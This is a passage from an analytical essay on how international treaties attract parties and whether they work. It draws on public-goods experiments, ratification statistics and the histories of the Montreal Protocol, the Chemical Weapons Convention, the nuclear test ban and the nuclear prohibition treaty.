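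More players joined when the members could set the minimum themselves. Members proposed a minimum after learning how many had joined, so a player who feared that others would free ride could join and then propose a low one. Measured as a percentage of the level that would have been best for the members, the binding minimum fell by about seven points with each extra member. Players were less likely to join after a round with a strict minimum. Contributions were higher than with no agreement, but the difference was only weakly significant, with ten groups under each rule.

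Participants in this experiment could not choose a minimum number of members, so it tests a minimum contribution rather than a participation threshold. When everybody had to take part, the lowest-proposal rule did much better, and average contributions reached 27.5 in the last five rounds. The published version, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2014), concluded that voluntary coalitions cooperate less effectively than groups with compulsory participation, which no treaty can impose on states.

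*Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) reports an experiment in which coalition members set their terms by unanimity, a qualified majority or a simple majority. The voting rule affected how many players joined and how much they committed, but made no significant difference to the players' overall welfare.

### Voting for a penalty

Players can also vote to change the payoffs so that they no longer earn more by holding back. *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2015) summarises two experiments in which Dal Bó and colleagues let players vote on fines in two-player games. In both, players earned more with the fine in place, but only about half voted for it. When players in the second experiment could vote again before each of five rounds, they learned, and by the end only two of twenty groups still played without the fine.

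Barrett and Dannenberg gave groups of five a harder choice, between a prisoner's dilemma and a tipping game. In their tipping game, a player who holds back gets nothing from the others' contributions. Some students could choose a version that paid everyone 10 points if all contributed, as much as full cooperation in the dilemma. Others could choose only a version that paid at most 8.

| Others who contribute | Dilemma: contribute | Dilemma: hold back | Tipping game (10): contribute | Tipping game (8): contribute | Either tipping game: hold back |
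|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 13 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

Each version had twenty groups. They voted by simple majority, played the chosen game for five rounds, and did this four times. Everybody could see how each person had voted and whether they had contributed.

When the tipping game offered 10, 57% of players chose it in the first vote and 91% in the last. All twenty groups ended up playing it. When it offered 8, either 11% or 14% chose it in the first vote (the paper gives both figures) and 51% in the last. Ten of the twenty groups never tried it.

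The ten groups that stayed with the dilemma had probably made a mistake. Every group that adopted a tipping game soon had all five players contributing. Among the groups offered the weaker alternative, the share of players contributing in the dilemma fell from 62% in the first round to 5% in the last. It averaged 10% over the final five rounds, which works out at 5.5 points per player, well short of 8. Because the groups chose for themselves, those that switched might have done better anyway. But among players who voted for the dilemma both before and after their group switched, three-quarters earned more once the others had outvoted them, though that comparison is only weakly significant.

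Partial success in the dilemma led to worse results in the end, because the better a group had cooperated in one phase, the more likely it was to choose the dilemma again, even though the cooperation usually faded. Players also avoided the tipping game if they doubted that the others would contribute.

Barrett and Dannenberg then tested trade penalties in an experiment on coercive trade agreements. Players voted on whether to tie free trade to contributions to a shared good, so that contributors put tariffs on those who stayed out. Under one rule, a single vote for linkage was enough to make everyone play the linked game. Under the other, linkage took effect only if a majority voted for it, with the required majority set at the tipping point.

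Players tried linkage more often when one vote was enough than when they needed a majority, but they were less likely to get everybody contributing. The majority rule left players better off overall, especially where the gains from trade were small compared with the gains from the shared good. These results support attaching a participation threshold to a trade penalty, although the players did not choose the threshold's size.

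### From students to governments

Most of these players were students with identical payoffs, and they made each decision for themselves.

When players have equal payoffs and three of the four have committed, the fourth is clearly free riding, and many players would rather lose a few points than allow it. Free riding is harder to judge among governments, since a poor state can say that it did little to cause the problem. The rule that the lowest proposal binds everyone should also work less well among unequal states, because the least interested state sets the terms for the rest. Dannenberg and colleagues suggested this as a possible reason why real treaties with such rules are often weak.

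The sums at stake in the laboratory were small, so participants lost little by refusing on principle. In the experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues, three volunteers who rejected an agreement gave up 3.3 points each at the lower return on contributions and 18.3 at the higher one. Raising this loss more than fivefold reduced refusals only from 77% to 63%, but the two-hour session paid about €24 on average. Governments with more at stake may be more willing to go ahead without full participation. Australia's environment minister said in 2001 that he did not think the Kyoto Protocol would succeed without the United States, yet most other countries went ahead.

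A player's vote also took effect at once. A government that signs may fail to get the treaty through parliament, and its successor may drop it, so other states can't read a signature as confidently as players could read a public vote. Players also had many chances to learn from their mistakes, while governments may wait years to see how a single treaty turns out. For that reason I'd expect the first votes, in which about half the players or fewer chose the better rules, to be a closer guide to governments than the last ones. (Governments do have advisers and years to study a draft, which students with a sheet of instructions do not.)

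None of these games included an accident or a victim. Players paid before anything went wrong, as states do under a preventive obligation, and could not promise compensation instead. The results therefore give no evidence on whether the same people would have been more willing to sign a remedial agreement.

The payoffs also leave out rivalry. In the tipping game that paid 8, a lone holdout got 5, losing 3 by staying out. A state that valued a military lead over the members at more than 3 would stay out even if everyone else had joined. The players could see every contribution after every round, while a rival state may be able to hide what it is doing.

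## Statistical studies of ratification and of treaty effects

Depositaries publish the date on which each state ratified each treaty, and under some treaties states report each year how much of a controlled substance they used. Researchers use these records to study which treaties attract parties and whether the parties then behave differently.

### Do stricter treaties attract fewer parties?

Many scholars expect treaties that require more of their members to have fewer members, a problem known as the dilemma of depth versus participation. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested this on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols, all open to every state. They counted how many states had ratified each one by 2006 and allowed for the number of years it had been open. They also read each treaty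 and recorded its features only as present or absent. For example, they counted a treaty as having specific obligations if it set numerical targets, as the Kyoto Protocol does.

Their regression model estimates how much each feature changes the number of ratifications if everything else stays the same. The ranges in the last column are based on the standard errors they reported.

| Feature of the treaty | Change in ratifications | 95% range |
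|---|---|---|
| Numerical targets | −30% | −49% to −4% |
| Monitoring | +6% | −22% to +43% |
| Enforcement | +6% | −22% to +44% |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | +1% to +65% |
| Aid for all parties | +79% | +21% to +165% |
| Aid for developing countries | +648% | about +360% to +1,110% |
| A secretariat of its own | −34% | −56% to −3% |

Numerical targets made states less likely to ratify, as the dilemma predicts. Monitoring and enforcement provisions had no clear effect, and the study concluded that countries do not appear to avoid treaties that contain them. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since the estimates still allow for an enforcement clause reducing ratifications by a fifth or increasing them by two-fifths. The study also accepts that many of these clauses may be nominal. Its example of an enforcement provision is the Kyoto body that reviews how the treaty is carried out, which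 would worry few finance ministries.

The estimated effect of aid to developing countries probably reflects something besides the money. The model predicts 64 ratifications for Kyoto, against 109 in the data. Without the aid, and with everything else unchanged, the prediction drops to about nine. Yet the European Union's fifteen members ratified Kyoto together in 2002, and they did not join because of aid to developing countries. Bernauer and colleagues point to a likely reason for the large estimate, which is that negotiators tend to write aid into treaties that need nearly every country to join.

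The same difficulty affects the result for strict duties. Negotiators who want many members may drop a demanding clause before the text is final, and the data contain only finished texts. Bernauer and colleagues answer that if bargaining had already fitted each treaty to its likely members, all treaties would have similar numbers of parties, but the treaties in their data have between 1 and 180. They also got similar results for rich and poor countries, large and small ones, and democracies and autocracies separately. These checks make it unlikely that bargaining explains the whole result, but they do not remove the bias, and Bernauer and colleagues think they probably underestimate how far specific obligations deter states. The trade-off may therefore occur mainly during negotiations, where a count of ratifications cannot detect it.

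Spilker and Koubi, two members of the same team, reached a less hopeful result with a different method. They followed 162 countries and 220 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000 and found that "hard" treaties, which they define partly by procedures for resolving disputes, do deter ratification. Countries whose constitutions require a legislative supermajority to approve a treaty were also less likely to ratify.

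The two findings may be compatible. Spilker and Koubi observed countries over time, so a treaty that states ratified slowly would look unattractive in their data even if it had many parties by 2006. Grouping several features under one label could also hide the differences that Bernauer and colleagues found between targets and dispute settlement.

Flexible terms seem to encourage ratification. Bernauer and colleagues cite several studies, including Jana von Stein's 2008 work on the climate treaties, as showing that more countries ratify treaties with escape clauses, which let a party suspend a duty in exceptional circumstances.

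All of these studies count Iceland and the United States as one ratification each, so they can show which treaties attract many states but not which ones reach their critical mass.

### Trade agreements that mention the ozone treaty

One way to raise participation is to write a treaty's duties into a trade deal. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, a World Bank working paper by Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), examines this for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-depleting gases. They found 44 regional trade agreements that require partners to comply with the Protocol, control these gases, or both. The earliest of these, including the North American Free Trade Agreement, took effect in 1994.

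Most states had already joined the Protocol by then, so the study covers four later amendments, each of which states had to ratify separately. A state that had not ratified an amendment counted as an outsider for the gases the amendment added, and parties could not trade those gases with it. The table gives the estimated increase in a country's chance of ratifying in a given year, as a range between the results of two statistical models.

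| Amendment | For each trade agreement | Extra for each ozone clause |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | 36–45% | 22–30% |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 14–33% | 34–180% |
| Montreal, 1997 | 5–61% | 10–112% |
| Beijing, 1999 | 8–48% | 16–77% |

Developing countries took 7.8 years on average to ratify the London amendment. If their chance of ratifying was the same every year, raising it by 30% would have cut the average to about six years. The clauses could only affect how soon states ratified, because every state had ratified all four amendments by 2014.

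A government that accepts an ozone clause may have been about to ratify anyway. The study's preferred model compares each country with itself over time, which accounts for permanent differences between countries but not for a change of government or policy. The evidence also comes from a treaty that already restricted trade with outsiders, so trade partners had a commercial reason to want each other to join. A clause referring to a treaty without such a restriction might increase ratification less.

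Lundberg and colleagues also compared countries' use of the gases, relative to their yearly limits, in the three years before and after each of 265 trade agreements. After a country signed an agreement without an ozone clause, its use of CFCs, the best-known ozone-depleting gases, rose by about 980 tonnes (weighted by damage to the ozone layer). Most countries had been well below their limits and stayed below them. After a country signed an agreement with a clause, its use fell further below the limit.

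Letting partners enforce the clause through the agreement's dispute procedure made no clear difference. The paper suggests that few countries were breaking the rules, so there was little to enforce. The comparison is also weak because only eight of the 44 agreements lacked an enforceable clause.

A treaty can also reduce the use of one gas while firms switch to another harmful one. For each 1% cut in the permitted level of HCFCs, which had replaced CFCs, emissions of HFCs rose by roughly 0.2%. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and the Montreal Protocol did not cover them until an amendment in 2016. A study that measured only HCFCs would miss the rise in HFC emissions.

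### States that would have complied anyway

Most parties used less than the ozone treaty allowed, but they may have done so without it. Bernauer and colleagues cite several studies, on subjects from human rights to security, which found that states were less likely to ratify a treaty if it would have forced them to change their behaviour. The states that ratify are then disproportionately those that were already complying, which is known as the selection problem.

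Suppose ten states discharge mercury into a shared sea, and a treaty caps each of them at 20 tonnes a year. Six states that are already installing filters join, and four that are not stay out. Suppose also that the treaty changes nothing at all:

| | Year before the treaty | Five years later | Five years later, had there been no treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the six parties | 18 | 12 | 12 |
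| Each of the four outsiders | 40 | 44 | 44 |

Measuring the treaty's effect requires the last column, which shows what each party would have discharged without the treaty and which nobody ever observes. Every party complies and discharges 32 tonnes less than an outsider, but that gap partly reflects the fact that the parties were cleaner to begin with. Comparing changes in discharges accounts for this starting difference. Discharges fell by 6 tonnes in each party and rose by 4 in each outsider, which would imply that the treaty cut discharges by 10 tonnes per party. This estimate is also wrong, because the parties would have installed the filters without the treaty.

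Selection can also make a useful treaty look harmful. Suppose the six parties joined because their discharges were about to rise from 18 tonnes to 30, and the treaty held them to 24. Their discharges still rose by 6 tonnes, compared with 4 among the non-parties, so the treaty appears to have added 2 tonnes per party when it prevented 6.

To estimate how members would have behaved without a treaty, researchers look for states whose reasons for joining had nothing to do with their future behaviour. Lundberg and colleagues argue that the date on which a trade agreement is signed is close to accidental, because no government can conclude the negotiations alone. This argument addresses the timing of agreements, but governments still chose which ones would have an ozone clause. An earlier version of the paper, *Trade, Emissions and Environmental Spillovers* (Abman, Lundberg and Szmurlo, 2022),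 reported that half of the agreements with a clause joined one developed country or bloc to one or more developing countries. Many of these agreements date from the years when developing countries were phasing the gases out. Developing countries often did so faster than required, which may explain some of the apparent effect of the clauses.

### What 224 evaluations add up to

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combined the existing studies of treaty effects across every field of policy. Writing for the campaign group Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman described a ten-year project that searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations. Only about 82 of these, covering 53 treaties, reported enough detail to combine statistically.

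Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The team found no measurable overall effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. The worst results were for the Convention on the Rights of the Child, whose ratification was followed by worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic reward and face few consequences for ignoring them. If so, it may have attracted governments whose records were about to get worse, as in the second mercury example, and the figures would not show that the convention caused the harm.

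Outside trade and finance, the only design choice associated with better results was an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no difference. Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that enforcement mechanisms did not matter for trade and finance treaties. A plausible explanation is that members of a trade treaty can enforce it themselves by closing their markets to a partner that breaks it.

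Even if enforcement clauses in general do not deter ratification, drafters may still lose parties by adding the kind of enforcement that Hoffman's team studied. Hoffman's team meant a specific penalty that a court, committee or other authority can impose, while Bernauer's category was loose enough to include Kyoto's review body. Some clauses in that category may be too weak to deter states. Selection also matters, since states may accept real penalties mainly where they already expect to comply.

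Larger negotiating forums were associated with smaller treaty effects, and Poirier singled out treaties among fewer than about five countries as doing better. The paper's proposed explanation is that consensus talks weaken a text as negotiators accommodate more governments. This is the same trade-off between depth and participation, but it occurs during negotiation, which a study of finished treaties cannot observe.

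The measured effects were larger when researchers evaluated a treaty at signature than at ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that the negotiations themselves change what governments do, through contact between officials and press attention. If they are right, a treaty that has too few parties to enter into force may already have had much of its effect. But a government may also sign just as its policy is changing for other reasons, and the effect would then look largest at signature even if the treaty did nothing.

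There are two reasons to read the study's title cautiously. According to the study, many treaties outside trade and finance "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied", which are very different conclusions. The study also combines results for different outcomes by converting each to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A Z-statistic measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, not how large it is. For example, a treaty estimated to cut pollution by 2%, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, scores 4, while one estimated to cut it by 20%, with a standard error of 10 points, scores only 2.

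A pool of statistical evaluations gives little weight to a success that scientists documented by other means, such as the ozone treaty's. Lundberg and colleagues call the treaty one of the most successful environmental agreements in history and cite atmospheric studies of falling emissions, but they note a shortage of rigorous economic studies of its effects.

Later writers have used the finding without disputing it. A comment on COVID-19 vaccines, *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, accepts that treaties without enforcement often fail but still considers a binding agreement on vaccines essential. In a 2025 commentary, summarised in Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*, Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater similarly argue that most environmental treaties have not been effective. They blame a system that produces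 many meetings and decisions but little change.

### Prevention and compensation in the data

None of the datasets used in these studies records whether a treaty imposes preventive or remedial obligations. Bernauer and colleagues coded targets, monitoring, enforcement, dispute settlement, aid and secretariats. Under this coding, a treaty that requires a licence for every shipment but sets no numerical target would count as having no specific obligations, as would a vague declaration. The published plan for the pooled study, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, proposed to compare treaties by subject, enforcement, outcome measure, number of countries and research method. A more recent model of treaty effectiveness, *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes*, scores membership, budget, treaty bodies and compliance procedures.

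No result in this section shows that states prefer duties to prevent harm over duties to repair it, or the reverse, or that either kind works better. Numerical targets can't stand in for this distinction, because many preventive treaties have none.

A researcher could add the category to the coding, which can be downloaded as *Dataset on Depth vs. Participation* (2013), but this would not easily settle the question. The data omit treaties that no state has ratified, so the kind of duty that most often fails to attract any ratifications would look more successful than it is. Many treaties also contain both kinds of duty, so the coder would have to decide which one dominates. There may also be few remedial treaties. If only ten of the 211 were remedial, the spread in the published model suggests that they would have to attract only about half as many ratifications as the others for the difference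 to be distinguishable from chance. Until someone does this work, the comparison has to rest on the histories of individual treaties.

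## Preventive treaties: ozone, chemical weapons and nuclear arms

Four preventive treaties use three kinds of participation threshold. The Montreal Protocol phases out gases that destroy the ozone layer. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires states that have them to destroy them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (the test ban treaty) bans nuclear explosions. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (the prohibition treaty) bans nuclear weapons.

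| | Montreal Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test ban treaty | Prohibition treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 11 ratifications covering two-thirds of 1986 consumption | 65 ratifications | 44 named states | 50 ratifications |
| Opened for signature | 1987 | 1993 | 1996 | 2017 |
| Time until entry into force | 1.3 years | 4.3 years | Not in force after 30 years | 3.3 years |
| Parties or ratifications | 198 | 193 | 179 | 75 |
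| Did the states with the technology join? | Yes | Nearly all | 35 of the 44, without the United States, Russia or China | None of the nine nuclear-armed states |
| What outsiders lose | Trade in the gases and in products containing them | Trade in some listed chemicals | Nothing | Nothing |
| What joining brings | Money and extra time for developing countries | Chemical trade, and inspection of rivals | Little that a signature does not bring | A vote at the treaty's meetings |

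### Ozone: a threshold that no country could block alone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard gases in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists argued that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone there, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in Vienna in March 1985 to study the problem, but set no limits. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 negotiators adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by 1998. *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a review by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes in detail how the protocol worked in its first decade.

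The Protocol was due to start on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven parties had ratified it and together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. It started on that day. The OECD review gives 1986 consumption for twenty countries and blocs, 1.15 million tonnes in all after weighting each gas by the damage it does to ozone. From those figures it is possible to work out who could have stopped the treaty by staying out:

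| Consumers that stay out | Share of 1986 consumption left | Enough for two-thirds? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 68.3% | yes, barely |
| European Community | 70.1% | yes |
| Japan, Russia | 77.0% | yes |
| European Community, Japan | 58.3% | no |
| United States, Japan | 56.5% | no |
| United States, European Community | 38.4% | no |

Counting consumption in the rest of the world would make each country's share slightly smaller, so the United States could not have blocked the Protocol alone. Any two of the three largest consumers could have blocked it together. A state can block a treaty with a weighted threshold alone only if its share exceeds the share that can be missing, which was a third for the Montreal Protocol and 45% for Kyoto.

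The threshold was based on past consumption, but most of the growth was expected in countries that had consumed little. China and India had nearly 40% of the world's people, about two billion, but accounted for about 4% of consumption in 1986. The Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year. At that level, China and India could have used 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of the 1986 total. The Protocol could therefore enter into force with eleven ratifications but without China and India, the two countries that could most easily have defeated its purpose.

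### Trade bans, extra time and a fund

The bans on trade with non-parties took effect in stages. From January 1990, parties could no longer import CFCs or halons (related gases used in fire extinguishers) from non-parties. A list of products containing these gases, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, took effect in May 1992, and parties then had a year to stop importing those products from non-parties.

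The rules on exports were looser at first. The 1987 text barred only developing-country parties from selling the gases to non-parties. Other parties could still do so, but from 1993 these sales would count towards the exporter's own consumption limit, which gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join. A 1990 amendment agreed in London banned all exports to non-parties.

The Protocol also raised the threat of a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards that factories had cleaned with the gases. For six years, electronics exporters could not rule out such a ban. In 1993 an expert panel advised that detecting traces of the gases would cost far more than the benefit to the ozone layer was worth, and the parties dropped the idea.

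The bans did not apply to a non-party that kept to the Protocol's limits and supplied data to prove it.

South Korea is the clearest case of these rules bringing in a reluctant state. Its production of the gases rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected the change to cost much more than any aid it would receive. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, largely to markets that the Protocol could close, and it joined in 1992.

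Despite the trade rules and the extra ten years, very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before 1990. China and India said openly that they would join only if they received money. The London meeting therefore created a fund to pay developing countries the extra costs of complying. Rich countries agreed on $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million, about four cents per person in China and India, to cover those two countries' accession. By November 2023, contributions to the fund had reached $5 billion, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024).

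India had been planning to expand its production of CFCs, and it worried about depending on rich countries for the replacement technology. It joined in 1992, when its potential export market was shrinking and the fund was available, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Joining did not restrict India at first, because the extra ten years allowed its consumption to grow, and it nearly tripled between 1986 and 1994. According to the OECD review, some countries rapidly acquired CFC plants to claim more compensation for closing them.

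### Trade rules or cheap substitutes?

Barrett argues that once enough countries had joined, the trade bans led the rest to join. Others think that the chemical industry made the Protocol possible. The CFC patents had expired by the late 1980s and the gases were no longer very profitable, while DuPont, the largest American producer, stood to profit from replacements. In October 1986, eleven months before the Montreal meeting, DuPont announced that alternatives could be sold in volume within five years, given the right incentives. There were also few producers to persuade, about fifteen by one count that the Stimson Center cites.

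Stephen Andersen, who worked on ozone at the US Environmental Protection Agency at the time, remembers the order of events differently. He told Inside Climate News that companies opposed the treaty until governments signed it, and thought they had blocked it. At an event he hosted in Montreal before the signing, the companies had almost nothing to show. Once the treaty existed, they looked at what they could sell and found more than they had expected.

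These accounts conflict less than they seem to. DuPont's announcement was conditional, and a binding treaty was the surest way to meet the condition. Producers also had much less at stake than their customers. American companies sold about $500 million worth of CFCs a year, while the goods and services that depended on them were worth $28 billion. The firms that bought CFCs wrongly expected replacements to be expensive. In 1989 DuPont expected that 32% of CFC use would give way to methods that needed no fluorocarbons, such as cleaning with water. Four years later it put the figure at 49%. Texas Instruments saved $300,000 a year by redesigning its production so that its circuit boards needed less cleaning.

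Cheap substitutes explain why the cuts went faster than planned, but they explain less well who joined and when. In 1990 nobody could be sure the substitutes would be cheap, and South Korea expected them to be expensive. The fund is a better explanation than the trade bans for when China and India joined, because the treaty text had included the ban on imports from non-parties since 1987. This comparison is uncertain, though, because the London meeting created the fund and tightened the export ban in the same week.

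The later amendments are a harder test of the trade rules. From August 1993, parties could not trade the gases added by the London Amendment with states that had not ratified it. Four years later, 47 of the Protocol's 163 parties still had not ratified the amendment. Every state eventually did, but the ban gave countries that hardly traded these gases little reason to hurry.

In the tipping model, a cheaper substitute or a payment from the fund lowers the net cost of joining, so a smaller trade loss is enough to make a state join. In the earlier ten-state example, cutting the cost of prevention from 3.5 to 2.5 reduces the critical mass from five other members to three, and so does paying each joiner 1. Substitutes, payments and trade losses all changed at about the same time, so membership figures can't show which of them led states to join. The OECD review takes a similar view, that the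 fund brought in China and India and that the trade rules then made joining worthwhile for nearly everyone else.

In *The experience of the Montreal Protocol*, DeSombre warns against treating the protocol as a general model. The gases it controlled were artificial and had a fairly narrow range of uses, and the scientific doubts were easier to settle than for most comparable problems. Industry's interests in the countries that used most of the gases could also be made to fit a phase-out.

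### Chemical weapons: a plain count and a deadline

The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications, from any states, to enter into force. It would do so 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no earlier than two years after it opened for signature in January 1993 (U.S. Department of State, *Article XXI Entry into Force*).

Hungary became the 65th state to ratify the Convention at the end of October 1996, which meant that it would take effect 180 days later. Neither the United States nor Russia had ratified, although they owned more than nine-tenths of the chemical weapons that states later declared. A state that had not joined by the time the Convention took effect would have no seat on its first executive council, its citizens could not serve as inspectors, and its chemical firms would face limits on trade. Another 22 states ratified before this deadline. The US Senate approved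 the Convention on 24 April 1997, and the United States ratified it the next day, four days before it came into force for 87 states. Russia joined in November.

The deadline probably affected the date of American ratification more than the decision to give up the weapons. In 1985 Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the US stockpile, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. The states with the largest stocks had mostly decided to give them up before the ratification threshold mattered.

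The limits on trade depend on how useful a chemical is for peaceful purposes. Parties may not trade with non-parties in the most dangerous group, which has almost no civilian use. Since April 2000 the ban has also covered a second group, which has some commercial uses. Parties may still export chemicals that industry uses in large quantities if the non-party's government certifies that they are for permitted purposes and will not be passed on. A country outside the treaty therefore keeps most of its ordinary chemical trade, and loses much less than South Korea would have lost by staying out of the Montreal Protocol.

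Joining also opens a state to inspection. Each party declares its stocks and relevant factories, and international inspectors visit them. A party that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, at short notice, and the suspected state has no right to refuse. No party requested one in the Convention's first 25 years.

The UN depositary's status page, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, lists 193 parties. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are the only UN members that are not parties. Israel has signed but not ratified, and North Korea probably has a large stockpile. Inspectors confirmed in July 2023 that the parties had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes.

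The Chemical Weapons Convention has been less effective against undeclared stocks. Syria joined in 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus and under the threat of American air strikes. Its accession led to the destruction of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the Convention's own investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons several times after joining.

### The test ban: forty-four vetoes

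The 44 states named in the test ban treaty's annex are those that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time, according to International Atomic Energy Agency lists. Several nuclear powers, including Britain, China and Russia, did not want to give up testing unless India, Pakistan and Israel did the same. India, one of the 44, objected to the clause and announced in June 1996 that it would not sign. Because India blocked agreement in the negotiating forum, other governments took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it that September.

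By November 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, according to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a summary in the Russian newspaper. Tonga was the latest, in July. Nine of the 44 named states are missing:

| Position | Named states |
|---|---|
| Signed, never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |
| Ratified in 2000, withdrew ratification in 2023 | Russia |

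The US Senate voted against ratifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, and no president has since obtained its approval. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) explains that Russia withdrew its ratification to have the same status as the United States. The legal change was small, because Russia still has a signatory's limited duty. Russia finished the last of its 32 monitoring stations in December 2023, weeks after withdrawing its ratification, and has kept sending their data to the treaty organisation's headquarters in Vienna, as the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*.

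States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before the treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen afterwards. Floyd (2026), in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future*, attributes the drop to governments that keep choosing restraint. India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three named states that never signed, carried out all the later tests. But the treaty was not the only reason other states stopped, because the main nuclear powers were already doing so. The last American test was in 1992, and France and China finished their final series in 1996, before they signed.

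The treaty also has effects without being in force. More than 90% of its planned 337 monitoring stations and laboratories are running, and the network can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tons of TNT, about 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. All 188 signatories get the data, including those that have not ratified, such as the United States and China, so these two countries already receive much of the benefit of ratifying.

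States cannot request an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force. This matters most for very small explosions. President Trump has accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny, and announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing. On-site inspectors could help settle such a dispute, but for now they can only practise. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed an inspection in Namibia.

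A treaty that requires ratification by many named states will probably not enter into force, even if each state is very likely to ratify. If each of the 44 had a 98% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would ratify would be 41%. At 95% each, it would be 10%. In practice, governments influence each other's decisions, which can make full ratification less likely. China has less reason to ratify while the United States stays out, and Russia withdrew its ratification because of the American position. Nine ratifications are missing, so no single state can bring the treaty into force, and each of the nine can cite the others as a reason not to ratify.

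A requirement that everyone join puts pressure on a state only if that state wants the treaty. India did not want the test ban. A state that wants to keep the option of testing loses nothing when the treaty fails to take effect, and it still benefits from the restraint of others. After thirty years, the 179 states that ratified the test ban have not written a new treaty without the refusers, though the theory warned they might. A test ban among states that do not test would gain them little.

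### The prohibition treaty: a plain count without the weapons

The campaigners and governments behind the prohibition treaty avoided the veto problem by not naming any states that had to ratify it before it could take effect. The nuclear-armed states stayed away from the talks, and negotiators adopted the text without them in July 2017. The treaty took effect on 22 January 2021, ninety days after the fiftieth ratification. Its parties may not develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons.

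At its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, the treaty had 75 parties and 26 more signatories. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. As the selection problem would predict, the states that joined were already doing what the treaty requires, since nearly all of them had given up nuclear weapons decades earlier under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Kommersant's *Чего с них ДЗЯть-то* (2026) notes that none of the 101 states that signed is breaking the ban.

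The number of weapons is the better measure of success, and it is not falling. A scientific group advising the parties counted about 12,200 warheads at the end of 2026 and thought increases were likely or possible in every nuclear-armed state except Israel. The treaty imposes no trade penalty on outsiders and offers them no money. Supporters hope it will make the weapons less respectable over time, and Melissa Parke, who heads the main campaign group behind it, said the conference was already affecting nuclear powers. She pointed to a British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and a French law that extended compensation to test victims. Both measures deal with past harm, and neither reduces the number of warheads.

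The treaty also requires parties to help people harmed by nuclear weapons and to clean up contaminated land. At the review conference the parties agreed on a UN programme to match affected communities with offers of money, but postponed a trust fund to pay for the work. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested 456 weapons, had proposed the fund. It was unclear who should pay into it, and the states that carried out most of the tests are not parties.

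### Choosing between a list and a count

The prohibition treaty would not be in force if its text had required the nine nuclear-armed states to ratify it. If the test ban had needed 65 ratifications from any states, as the chemical convention did, it would have taken effect by the end of 2001. Britain, France and Russia had ratified by then, and inspectors could have visited sites in countries that were parties. However, some of the 179 might not have ratified if the treaty had been likely to take effect, because they would have been committing to more. The United States and China would still have been free to test.

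The test ban treaty would not be in force even if its annex had named only the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. Of those five, only Britain and France currently have ratifications in place.

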